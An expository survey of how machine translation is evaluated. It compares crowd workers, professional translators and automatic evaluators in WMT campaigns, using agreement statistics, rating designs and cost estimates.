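Crowd workers might prefer machine translations because they are literal rather than because they are fluent. In the 2018 experiment by Läubli and colleagues, translators who read only the English judged the machine's single sentences less favorably than translators who also saw the Chinese. This result fits the literalness explanation better than the fluency one, but it doesn't prove it, because the two groups were different people answering different questions.

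Freitag and colleagues' paraphrased translation is less clear evidence, because the crowd penalized the paraphrasing less than the professionals did. A stronger test would add a correct and fluent but free translation of the medicine sentence, such as "Her physician told her to stay on the drug for the time being." If raters scored it well below an equally fluent and correct but more literal version, they would be rewarding literal wording.

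Reference bias may help explain why the human translation came last in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*. It can't be the general explanation, since the SQM crowds of 2021 saw no reference and still rated machine translations almost as highly as human ones.

There is better evidence that raters miss errors because of haste than because of fluency. In the trial of Error Span Annotation, raters marked only 56% of the planted random words, even though those errors weren't fluent. In the Yandex studies, slower and more carefully selected non-translators marked far more errors than WMT's annotators. And the crowd workers who corrected so little in Castilho and colleagues' 2017 study had no financial reason to spend longer on a sentence.

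Fluency may also mislead raters more when they hurry. A rater who skims can still notice broken grammar, but has to compare a smooth sentence with the source to find that a "not" is missing. Clark and colleagues make a similar point about crowd tasks that reward speed, where workers can judge a text's form without reading it closely. If haste does add to the effect of fluency, extra time should help raters most with errors in fluent sentences, and slow raters should deduct nearly as many points for a missing "not" in a smooth sentence as in a clumsy one. Fluency probably makes errors easier to miss, but there is stronger evidence that raters miss them because of haste and weak knowledge of the source language.

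Some disagreements between the crowd and professional translators can be explained without fluency. The eight Chinese-to-English systems of 2021 were mostly too close for the crowd's ratings to separate, but that doesn't explain why the crowd missed the gap between human and machine translations.

A preference for fluent text doesn't always favour machines. In the Russian translations from WMT 2024, the two best systems scored higher than the human translator on accuracy but lower on fluency, so a rater who gave fluency too much weight would have favoured the human translator.

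## How reliable are professional translators as raters?

Most of the comparisons so far treat professional translators' ratings as correct. For example, Popov and colleagues reported that WMT's annotators found about a quarter of the severe errors that two translators had marked. That figure is informative only if those errors are real and other translators would have marked much the same ones.

### How often professionals agree

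In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple measured agreement in three sets of annotations. The first was WMT's 2023 MQM annotation, in which professional translators marked errors in three independent rounds. Apple had commissioned the second set, also in MQM, for web page text in 70 language pairs. A vendor hired professional annotators who were fluent in the source language and had native-level command of the target language, and two of them marked each segment. The third set was WMT's 2025 ESA annotation for 14 language pairs, where not all the raters were translators.

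The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. If two annotators mark the same number of errors, F1 is the share of marks that match. In the first column, two marks match if they overlap by at least one character, even if the annotators chose different categories or severities.

| Annotations | Any error | Major errors | Minor errors | Segments without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
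| WMT 2023, MQM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Apple, 70 language pairs, MQM | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| WMT 2025, ESA | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Even among WMT's translators, only about half of the errors one person marked overlapped with anything a second person marked. Agreement was lower on minor errors than on major ones in both WMT sets, though not in Apple's. Almaghout and colleagues consider minor errors especially important because the best systems now differ mainly in those. The segments were also long, often around 140 words, so annotators had many chances to disagree about whether a translation was completely free of errors.

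Agreement on scores was low too. Krippendorff's alpha was well below the usual minimum of 0.667 for both language pairs from 2023. In Apple's set, it reached that level for only a few pairs, including Russian to English and Chinese to English. It was lowest for pairs without English, most of which involve languages with few translation resources. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, it was around zero or negative. For both of these pairs, one language model agreed much better with one of the two rounds of human ratings than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in one round.

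Raters can agree closely without judging carefully. For English to Egyptian Arabic, alpha was above 0.90 because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions required a zero for such translations, so agreeing on them took little skill.

Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that 0.667 may be an unrealistic threshold for such a subjective task. Differences in strictness also lower alpha. The low overlap between marked errors is harder to explain by strictness, though a strict annotator will mark some things that a lenient one lets pass.

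The team gave the same tasks to four language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. On the 2023 data, people's marks overlapped more with each other's (0.51) than with any model's (0.39 to 0.44). On Apple's data, Gemini's scores agreed with people's significantly better than people agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in seven. Twenty of those 25 were pairs without English, where human agreement was weakest. The researchers warn against concluding that a model can replace people on these pairs, since exceeding such low agreement proves little. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also more than a year old when the paper appeared.

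### What a second look finds

Two translators may mark different errors because they have different opinions, or because each has overlooked some. *MQM Re-Annotation*, an October 2025 paper from Google, separates these explanations by having translators revise existing annotations. Eighteen professional translators who regularly do MQM annotation worked on news from WMT 2023, with three annotating each document. One of the three then revised their own annotations, and the other two revised each other's. Translators also revised annotations produced by automatic systems. None of them knew where the annotations they were revising came from.

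The table gives the average changes as a percentage of the errors already marked.

| Language pair | Whose marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | their own | 10.9% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 30.1% |
| | another translator's | 25.3% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| | automatic | 28.7% | 23.3% | 48.0% | 173.8% |
| English to German | their own | 10.2% | 6.4% | 83.4% | 41.0% |
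| | another translator's | 20.9% | 11.7% | 67.3% | 54.6% |
| | automatic | 24.9% | 27.6% | 47.5% | 202.1% |

When translators reviewed their own German annotations, they deleted an average of 10 errors for every 100 they had marked and added 41. The same person made both passes, so the additions can't come from disagreement between raters, and a single pass by a professional evidently misses many errors. Opinion matters too, since translators deleted about twice as many of the errors a colleague had marked as of their own. Some additions may also be errors the translator noticed the first time but considered too trivial to mark.

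The additional marks aren't necessarily correct, and there is no list of true errors to check them against, so the researchers tested whether revision made separate groups of translators agree more. They compared one translator's annotations with those of the two others who had worked on the same document, before and after revision. For English to German, the F1 score for the characters marked as errors rose from 0.32 to 0.39, and agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal, rose from 57% to 66%. For Chinese to English, the increases were from 0.31 to 0.36 and from 53% to 57%. The translators who revised their own work had not seen the others' marks, so they couldn't have copied them. But they may share professional habits, which they would also apply more consistently on a second pass.

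Translators who revise someone else's work may accept it too readily. To test this, the researchers added errors at random places in one document for each language pair. On average, translators left 13% of them unchanged in English and 25% in German. Most did better than average, but one German rater left 79% unchanged.

Automatic drafts of error annotations are cheaper than a first pass by a translator. People starting from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the two automatic systems, which were built on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Even so, translators who began with an automatic draft usually came closer to the revised human annotations than those who started from scratch. They also took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German.

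### How the choice of rater can change a ranking

Raters also differ in how severely they judge what they notice. In 2022, WMT asked everyone who rated certain language pairs to score the same set of about 100 segments. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, analysed the results for six language pairs, each with 8 to 17 raters. They don't identify these raters as professional translators. The year before, WMT had used a mixture of researchers, paid professionals and people from the platform Toloka to rate most such translations.

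Although all raters scored the same translations in the same order, the median Spearman correlation between two raters ranged from only 0.14 for English to Chinese to 0.48 for English to Czech. Some raters used the whole scale from 0 to 100, while others kept close to its tick marks. One English-to-Japanese rater never gave a score below 52, and another rater scored every segment between 83 and 87.

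Such differences can change a ranking if the raters don't share the systems out evenly. Suppose that systems A and B are equally good. A lenient rater gives both an average of 85, and a harsh one gives both 65. The lenient rater happens to score 60% of A's translations and 40% of B's, and the harsh rater scores the rest:

A: 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 65 = 77

B: 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 65 = 73

A now leads by 4 points only because of who rated what. More ratings would not help if the assignment stayed equally uneven.

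Standardising the scores would remove this lead, but it can introduce a different error. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, illustrates this with sets of four scores. A score of 50 standardises to 0 in a set of 25, 50, 50 and 75, where it is the average, but to 0.39 in a set of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and to −0.39 in a set of 25, 50, 75 and 100. This correction is right if the sets differ because some raters are more severe, but if one rater received worse translations, it gives those translations an undeserved boost. The risk grew after 2018, when WMT began to assign whole documents, because raters often no longer saw an even mix of systems.

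Organisers can distinguish these cases with a shared set of segments, like the one from 2022. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) describes a simple way to use one. If the agreed average for the shared set is 3.0 and a rater's average is 3.2, the organisers subtract 0.2 from all of that rater's scores. This corrects for leniency, but it can't add distinctions the rater never made. Someone who scores everything between 83 and 87 provides little information about which translation is better.

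Neighbouring sentences affect scores too. Knowles and Lo found that people scored an undamaged translation 1.9 points lower on average if they had already seen one of WMT's deliberately damaged test sentences in the same document. They recommend leaving these repeated ratings out of a system's average, since they could lower the scores of systems whose documents happened to be used as tests.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to assign raters, using only professional translators. Thirteen translators used MQM to annotate output from WMT 2022, and three of them rated every translation of each document. They produced nearly 140,000 segment ratings for English to German and English to Chinese. The researchers then simulated many smaller evaluations by drawing subsets of the ratings, and checked how often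 two evaluations of the same design agreed.

Stable ranking probability is a strict measure. Suppose that in one simulated evaluation, system A scores significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. A second evaluation confirms this result only if A again scores better than B and C better than D, whether or not the differences are significant this time. A single reversal counts as a failure. Stable ranking probability is the share of such comparisons that succeed.

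Rankings were much more stable when the same person rated all the translations of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, helped less, because it evens out the effect of a rater's strictness but not of their reaction to a particular text. On a fixed budget, rating each translation once also worked better than rating half as many documents twice.

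Riley and colleagues' results suggest that the gain in stability from this kind of assignment justifies some tedium for raters, who must read the same text over and over. Knowles and Lo had dismissed it as impractical because raters would tire of the repetition, but Freitag and colleagues used it in 2021.

### Why rankings can be stable when raters disagree

Riley and colleagues also compared pairs of translators who had rated the same documents. The agreement between their rankings of the systems, measured by Kendall's tau, depended heavily on how many documents each ranking was based on.

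| Basis of the ranking | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All documents that both translators rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

In a single document, a few errors that one translator marked and the other missed can decide the ranking, but these differences average out over many documents. The pairs who rated Chinese shared about 90 documents, while those who rated German shared at most 52, which may partly explain why agreement rose more for Chinese.

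A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, gives an idea of how fast this happens. If two raters' scores for the systems correlate at r on one document, and their errors on different documents are independent, their averages over n documents will correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For r = 0.2, this gives:

| Documents | Correlation between the raters' averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
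| 25 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

Two translators can therefore disagree about most individual documents and still produce nearly the same ranking, much as the professionals in Freitag and colleagues' 2021 study did. But averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular translation is safe to publish.

Averaging professional translators' ratings, like averaging a crowd's, can't remove a bias that all the raters share, such as a dislike of some harmless feature of machine output. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a method that makes rankings more stable could also make them less accurate.

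### When translators set the standard

This possibility is a reason to object in principle to studies that define the true errors as those translators mark, because anyone who disagrees with the translators is then wrong by definition. Suppose a text contains ten errors, and the translators who set the standard mark six of them, along with two phrases they merely dislike. A non-translator who marks only the other four errors scores zero for both recall and precision, although every mark is right. Another translator who marks the same six errors and two disliked phrases scores 100% on both.

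The objection also applies to Freitag and colleagues' conclusion that some automatic metrics "can outperform human crowd workers", since they used professionals' MQM scores as the standard. Crowd workers would have scored lower for noticing something the professionals overlooked.

Professional translators don't do very well against such a standard. In Popov and colleagues' study, their recall of severe errors fell from 65.3% to 54.0% when the researchers counted only marks that the translator had rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity. So even professionals often notice the same problem but disagree about how serious it is.

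The objection matters most if the other raters marked real errors that translators tend to ignore. In the earlier of the two Russian studies, 90% of the marks made by WMT's annotators matched the translators' marks, so these annotators mainly found fewer errors, not different ones. The objection is more serious for the in-house non-translators in that study, because about a third of their marks matched nothing the translators had marked. Some of these were probably real errors, given how many the translators in *MQM Re-Annotation* added on a second look.

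Defenders of the professional standard can also point out that MQM requires raters to mark where each error is. Anyone who knows German can check that the smooth translation in the medicine example leaves out "nicht". Most serious errors of meaning can be checked this way. Awkward phrasing often can't, and it is mainly in these cases that a standard set by translators could count other raters as wrong for having different preferences. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting errors, or by testing readers' understanding as Callison-Burch did.

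### What translators value and what readers value

Style can matter as much as literal meaning in a literary translation, so translators and readers have more room to disagree. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) compared published human translations of 188 paragraphs with the output of nine systems, across four language pairs, in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* Four students of linguistics, computational linguistics or translation rated the translations with MQM and SQM, the 0-to-6 scale. For a sample of the paragraphs, they also chose the best and worst of four or five translations.

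Four professional translators rated samples with SQM. Two had published literary translations, and the other two were experienced academic translators. The table shows how often each method ranked the human translation above those of the strongest systems, including GPT-4o, Google Translate and DeepL.

| Language pair | Students, MQM | Students, SQM | Students, best and worst | Professionals, SQM |
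|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| English to German | 35.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| German to Chinese | 30.0% | 25.0% | 95.0% | – |
| English to Chinese | 45.8% | 25.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 42.7% | 42.5% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

On the SQM scale, the professionals put the human translations 1.8 points ahead of GPT-4o on average, while the students put them only 0.4 ahead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that students lack the experience to express subtle differences on such a scale. But the same students usually picked the human translation when they had to choose the best one, so they could often tell it was better. Part of the difference between the two methods arises because translations can tie on the scale but not when raters must choose a single best one.

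The study judges a method by how often it puts the human translation first. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because literary translators know the whole book, have professional training and can research its cultural background. Still, if a rater preferred GPT-4o's version, that preference would count as evidence against the method. With only one or two professionals per language pair, the averages depend heavily on individual taste. The students' scores agreed about as well with the professionals' (average tau of 0.36) as with another student's (0.35).

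The professionals also objected to counting errors at all. Literary translators sometimes leave something out or change the meaning slightly because the sentence works better that way, and MQM would penalise both. Conversely, the student annotators found no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, but Zhang and colleagues considered those translations weaker in wording or style than the human versions. MQM therefore isn't clearly the right standard for literary translation, even when professionals apply it.

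Other readers seem to share translators' preference for human translations. If they didn't, translators' ratings would be a poor guide for publishers. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), creative writers and copy editors who read only the English strongly preferred human translations to Google Translate's, as literary translators did. However, these people also work with language professionally, and the system is now old. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) found the same preference among readers.

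For instructions or news, readers may care less than translators about small flaws. The extra errors that translators marked in the earlier Russian study were mostly minor. Whether such errors should affect a ranking depends on what people will use the translations for, and translators can't decide that for readers.

### Whether translators favour human work

Translators also have a stake in the result, because a finding that machines match people could mean less work for them. Researchers limit this bias by not telling raters which translation came from a machine, as Läubli, Sennrich and Volk did in 2018. Raters may still be able to guess. Zhang and colleagues found that machine translations kept closer to the sentence structure of the original than human ones did, which an experienced translator might recognise.

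Professionals don't consistently put human translations first, though, as they would if this bias were strong. In 2018, translators who judged the adequacy of single sentences chose the machine translation slightly more often than the human one. In Riley and colleagues' data, translators gave the human translation the best average score for Chinese, but for German they preferred the system Online-W, which received 0.81 penalty points per segment to the human translator's 0.98.

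## Who rates translations now, and what automatic evaluators take over

WMT has changed its raters several times. At first, researchers who took part in the contest did most of the rating. The organisers used some crowd workers in 2013 and dropped them in 2014 because agreement was so low. In 2017 they brought crowd workers back for translations into English, after a filtered crowd's scores closely matched the researchers' in a trial. Researchers continued to rate most other directions, though contract translators did a third of that work by 2020. According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, WMT later moved towards paid professionals who work from the source, because of findings that crowds overlook subtle errors. In 2024 it adopted Error Span Annotation (ESA), and Kocmi and colleagues described the raters for every language pair as professional translators.

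### WMT's raters in 2025

In their report on the 2025 campaign, Kocmi and colleagues call the raters "professional annotators", a term that covers very different groups. The agreement figures are correlations between raters' scores on translations that everyone working on the same language pair had rated.

| Translation direction | Raters | Raters per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese and Japanese | translators or linguists with experience of rating, supplied by Microsoft | 39 and 40 | 0.23 and 0.28 |
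| English to Estonian | translators from an agency | 8 | 0.53 |
| English to Icelandic | translators with 3 to 25 years' experience | 5 | 0.69 |
| English to Italian | employees of the AI company Cohere who regularly assess language models' output | 7 | 0.51 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | linguists, researchers, annotators and students at Charles University | 7 | 0.35 |
| Czech to German, English to Czech | the same university | 1 each | – |
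| English to Ukrainian, Russian, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian, Maasai and Bhojpuri | Toloka's "paid expert crowd" | 2 to 6 | 0.17 to 0.96 |
| English to Korean, Japanese to Chinese | translators from an agency, using MQM | – | – |

Toloka's crowd, whose members had to have a good record on the platform, rated more language pairs than any other group. Kocmi and colleagues say that all raters earned a fair wage for their country, but give no amounts.

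The organisers stopped planting damaged translations as a check, because rating them cost money and didn't reliably identify poor raters. Instead, everyone who used ESA for a language completed the same control task, which lets researchers estimate how strict and reliable each person is. WMT also collected two ESA ratings of every segment.

A researcher with translation experience examined the Serbian ratings from Toloka's crowd. Raters had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian and marked errors in some correct passages. They had also scored translations in the wrong alphabet anywhere from 10 to 90. The researcher then re-rated nine versions of each of 40 documents. The same four translations, three by machines and one by a person, were nearly always at the top in both sets of ratings. But two other systems, Claude 4 and Online-B, did notably worse the second time, and Kocmi and colleagues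 think the official ratings may have undervalued the human translation.

WMT had a human translation for 15 of the 16 language pairs, and it reached the top group in only six. The results differ by type of rater:

| Raters | Pairs with a human translation | Human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Translators from agencies or the Icelandic institute | 4 | 4 |
| Microsoft's translators and linguists | 2 | 1 |
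| Charles University | 3 | 0 |
| Toloka's crowd | 6 | 1 |

If the six top places had fallen at random among the 15 pairs, the first two groups would have had five or more of them only about 1% of the time. Critics of crowd rating would expect this pattern, but WMT didn't assign languages to raters at random, and machines may be weaker in Estonian and Icelandic than in Russian and Ukrainian. The human translations also differed in quality. Kocmi and colleagues note that these translations get less editing than a published book or a sworn translation.

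### Rating several translations at once

In contrastive ESA, raters see several translations of a document side by side, mark the errors in each, and score each segment from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The scale comes with written descriptions, so a score of 65 to 80, for example, means the translation needs light proofreading. Raters can return to earlier screens if they notice a problem late.

Zouhar and colleagues published a test of their method in July 2026. Professional translators rated nine systems and one human translator on 97 English-to-Japanese segments from WMT 2025, with one to four translations on screen at a time.

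| Translations on the screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two raters' scores | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | joint 4th |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 3rd |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which took 31% less time than showing one and brought the raters' scores closest together. Part of the time saved may come from less thorough work, because translators marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations than with one. They also weren't more consistent with themselves, since two scores from the same person for the same translation differed by 10.5 points on average, compared with 9.7 when each translation appeared alone.

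A strong translation on the screen lowered its neighbours' scores by about half a point. Random grouping should spread this small effect across systems.

The human translation rose from fifth place to third as translators saw more alternatives, but it came first in WMT's official ratings for this language pair. Both groups of raters were experienced, so professional status doesn't determine how a human translation ranks. The official evaluation also included fiction, which this test left out.

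### Plans for WMT 2026

For 2026, WMT (2026) announced contrastive rating for 23 language pairs and promised that people would rate every system except obviously broken ones. In 2025, automatic metrics had chosen which systems people rated, roughly 18 out of about 40 per pair. The organisers also decided not to publish another preliminary ranking based on metrics.

To afford this, they planned to collect fewer and fewer ratings of the weaker systems as the evaluation went on. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, show how such sampling can work. Every system first gets a few ratings, which produce a provisional ranking. After that, the chance that a system receives the next rating is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With four systems, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If the ranking stays the same, 1,000 further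 ratings would divide like this:

| Current rank | Equal sampling | Sampling by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 480 |
| 2 | 250 | 240 |
| 3 | 250 | 160 |
| 4 | 250 | 120 |

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the top two systems falls from 2.2 points to 2.0, while for the bottom two it rises from 2.2 to 3.0. The rule therefore makes comparisons between the best systems more precise and those between weak systems less precise. Zouhar and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal if a particular formula gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking and if scores vary equally for all systems. In simulations with WMT data, it ranked the top systems better than equal sampling did.

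Systems with more ratings may have been scored on harder or easier segments than the rest. The researchers correct for this by treating each score as the sum of the system's quality, the segment's difficulty and random noise. They can then estimate the missing scores and compare all systems on the same segments. This correction would not remove a bias that the raters share. If raters overrate a fluent system early on, the rule assigns them more of its translations.

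Human translations will also be used less. According to the instructions for automatic evaluators (WMT, 2026), any references will be machine translations that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed. A tie between a system and such a reference would be poor evidence of human parity.

### An automatic evaluator at the level of professionals

Crowd workers became popular because they were cheap, and automatic evaluators can now be cheap too. In 2021, some metrics' scores matched professionals' ratings more closely than WMT's human ratings did. If software can also find individual errors, organisers could use it for most of the rating and pay a few experts to check the results.

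The best evidence for this comes from ORBIT, which Popov and colleagues presented in October 2026. Its simpler version gives a language model short instructions and two examples of translations with errors marked. The model lists each error with its category and severity, then scores accuracy and fluency. In the fuller version, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write such a report. Claude then merges the three, because a simple vote wouldn't work when models can mark different stretches of text for the same error or disagree about its severity.

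The researchers compared ORBIT with two professional translators' annotations of 600 English-to-Russian translations, the same standard they had used for their human raters.

| Rater | Recall, all errors | Recall, severe errors | Precision, all errors | Chose the better translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional translator | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| ORBIT with GPT-5.4 alone | 51.5% | 74.7% | 46.2% | 67.0% |
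| ORBIT with three models | 60.3% | 82.0% | 45.8% | 69.3% |

The three-model version found more of the errors marked in the standard than another translator did, with slightly better precision. It was worse than the translator at choosing the better of two translations by error penalties, but matched or beat the translator when choosing by separate accuracy or fluency scores. Merging three different models raised the F1 score from 48.7 to 52.1, but merging three runs of one model achieved most of that gain, reaching 50.8.

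In these results, two marks match if they overlap by even one character, which favours an evaluator that marks long stretches of text. Under a stricter rule that gives partial credit for partial overlap, the translators' F1 score falls to about 40. The single-model versions of ORBIT with Claude and Gemini fall further, to 36.8 and 39.6. ORBIT often finds the right place in a sentence, but it is less exact than a translator about which words are wrong.

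Popov and colleagues also chose ORBIT's design by comparing alternatives on these same 600 translations, which probably makes its results look somewhat better than they would on new texts. In tests on other languages, which are a useful check, the three-model version agreed with one annotator from WMT's 2023 MQM annotations better than a second annotator did. Its F1 score was 39.7 for English to German and 49.9 for Chinese to English, compared with 35.7 and 42.9 for the second annotator.

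On WMT's 2025 ESA annotations, the comparison was less clear. For English to Chinese, ORBIT marked 59.8% of the major errors in one person's annotations, while a second person marked 17.8% of them. But only 9.2% of ORBIT's marks matched any of the first person's. ORBIT may have raised many false alarms, or the annotators may have overlooked many errors, and we can't determine which from the ratings.

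Experts still seem to matter when software does the rating. Giving an earlier model examples based on WMT's 2025 annotations lowered its F1 score from 39.3, with no examples, to 37.0. Examples that several professional translators had discussed and agreed on raised the score. A small amount of careful expert work may therefore be more useful than a large collection of hurried ratings.

### What a rating costs

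Popov and colleagues estimate that one professional's annotation of 10,000 translations would cost $48,920. The three-model version of ORBIT would cost $1,720, or about a twenty-eighth as much, although their summary puts the saving at roughly 20 times. Earlier crowd studies also reported what they paid. Dividing by the number of translations gives these approximate costs:

| Rater | Cost per translation |
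|---|---|
| Crowd workers ranking sentences, Callison-Burch | 0.2 cents |
| Crowd workers rating adequacy, Graham and colleagues, after discarding failed batches | 2 cents |
| Bilingual crowd workers, Goto and colleagues | 9 cents |
| In-house non-translators, Popov and colleagues | 65 to 69 cents |
| Professional translators, Popov and colleagues | $4.89 |
| ORBIT with one model | 0.2 to 3.9 cents |
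| ORBIT with three models | 17 cents |

The amounts aren't adjusted for inflation, and the early crowds mostly judged single sentences, while Popov and colleagues' segments averaged 377 characters. Even so, ORBIT with three models isn't obviously cheaper than an anonymous crowd was, though that crowd earned very little and marked no errors. ORBIT is most clearly cheaper than people who annotate carefully, costing about a quarter as much as even the in-house non-translators. Organisers also don't have to recruit and train a new group for every language.

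Suppose that ORBIT rated 10,000 translations by 20 systems, and professionals checked 500 of them. This would cost about $4,170, less than a tenth of the price of having professionals rate everything. The check would reveal a gross failure, but it would cover only 25 translations per system. If the gap between the professionals' scores and ORBIT's had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap for one system would have a standard error of 20 / √25, or 4 points. The professionals could easily miss that ORBIT overrated one system by 3 points, which is enough to change the order of close competitors.

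### When systems learn from the evaluator

WMT's 2025 contest shows how an automatic ranking can go wrong. Automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for every language pair but one. Human raters also ranked it highly for several languages, including second for Russian and Czech, but they placed it between 8th and 12th for Japanese.

This is probably because its developers had trained it to score highly with automatic evaluators. They used XCOMET-XXL and a version of GEMBA, which prompts a language model to judge translations. WMT's automatic ranking included evaluators closely related to both. The system could therefore have learned to produce features that these evaluators wrongly score highly, as well as those that make a translation good. Some other systems generate many translations of a sentence and keep the one that a metric scores highest. Kocmi and colleagues had warned in their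 preliminary report that the automatic ranking might favour such systems.

The gap was widest for Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking, but people gave its translations an average of 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. Many translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and raters had to give these a zero. An evaluator can't detect this mistake without information about which variety the text should be in.

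Fluency can also mislead automatic evaluators. Lavie and colleagues report that some evaluators in WMT's 2025 test gave good scores to fluent text that had nothing to do with the source. The best language models ranked systems well, but simpler metrics that compare a translation with a reference did better on single segments. Evaluators were also much worse than people at marking errors, but this finding may already be out of date, because ORBIT uses newer models and comes much closer to professionals. Even with better evaluators, the problem with Shy-hunyuan-MT would remain, because developers can train a system on any evaluator they have access to.

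### When people start from a machine's marks

Software can mark likely errors for raters to correct instead of replacing the raters. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators rated English-to-German output from WMT 2023 this way. A version of GEMBA built on GPT-4 marked possible errors, and the translators removed, changed or added marks before giving their own score.

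| Result | Ordinary ESA | ESA with machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |

Time per segment fell by only a tenth, but time per error fell by more than half, mainly because the final annotations contained over three times as many errors. GEMBA had supplied an average of 1.51 marks per segment, so the software did much of the searching.

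Skipping some segments altogether could save more. GEMBA found no errors in about 24% of them, and translators usually left these unmarked too, with an average score of 95. When the researchers replaced all those scores with 100, only one pair of the 13 translations swapped places in the ranking. WMT could save almost a quarter of the budget with little effect on the ranking. But if GEMBA misses an error like the missing "not" in the medicine example and the segment is skipped, nobody will check it.

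The researchers looked for signs that translators accepted the machine's marks without thinking. Translators made as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning. After a document in which GEMBA had left an obvious planted error unmarked, they kept only 73% of its suggestions, compared with 84% just before. They marked 71% of these planted errors themselves, while translators without machine help marked 56%. Yet they scored the damaged translation lower than the undamaged one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% without help. The planted errors were random words, so the test doesn't show how well people notice a fluent mistranslation that the machine has missed.

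Higher agreement between raters doesn't prove their ratings are accurate either, because they all started from GEMBA's marks and may have made the same mistakes. GEMBA ran on GPT-4, and both it and the translators who used it ranked a GPT-4 system first. The researchers suggest using different language models to guard against bias towards a model's own output. They also advise against using such ratings to test automatic metrics, since the ratings would favour the metric that produced the marks.

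In a similar study of ORBIT by Popov and colleagues, one group of professionals annotated 600 translations on their own, then revised their annotations after reading ORBIT's reports. The errors they marked rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment, and their average accuracy score fell from 76.6 to 72.3. ORBIT itself had marked 8.09 errors per segment and given an average score of 60.2, so the professionals didn't simply copy it. It is unclear whether ORBIT caused the increase, because translators also mark many more errors when they revise their own annotations without new suggestions. A second group, who saw the reports before they began, marked only 6.00 errors per segment.

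### Where crowds and volunteers still rate

Automatic evaluators are least dependable for languages with little text to learn from, and these languages often also have few professional translators. In 2025, WMT considered its usual metrics too uncertain for Maasai and Bhojpuri, so its automatic ranking counted only the short character sequences that each system's output shared with a reference translation. The four Maasai raters from Toloka gave even the human translation an average of 9.6 out of 100, and their agreement was 0.17. Either the translation was very poor or something went wrong in the rating, and it is hard to know which without other qualified raters.

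For such languages, organisers may have to look beyond translation agencies. The 2026 contest includes Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of Italy, and WMT lists a Ladin cultural institute and a council for Ligurian heritage among its partners for translation and evaluation. Volunteers can also help. Basque volunteers ranked three systems in nearly the same way as a professional did, but they undervalued the human translations.

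Outside machine translation, large crowds still vote on language models' answers. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a request, see answers from two models and choose the better one. The site combines the votes using a rating system like the one for chess players. This works well when users can judge the answers. Someone who asks for a translation into a language they can't read can judge little except how it looks, no matter how many other people vote.
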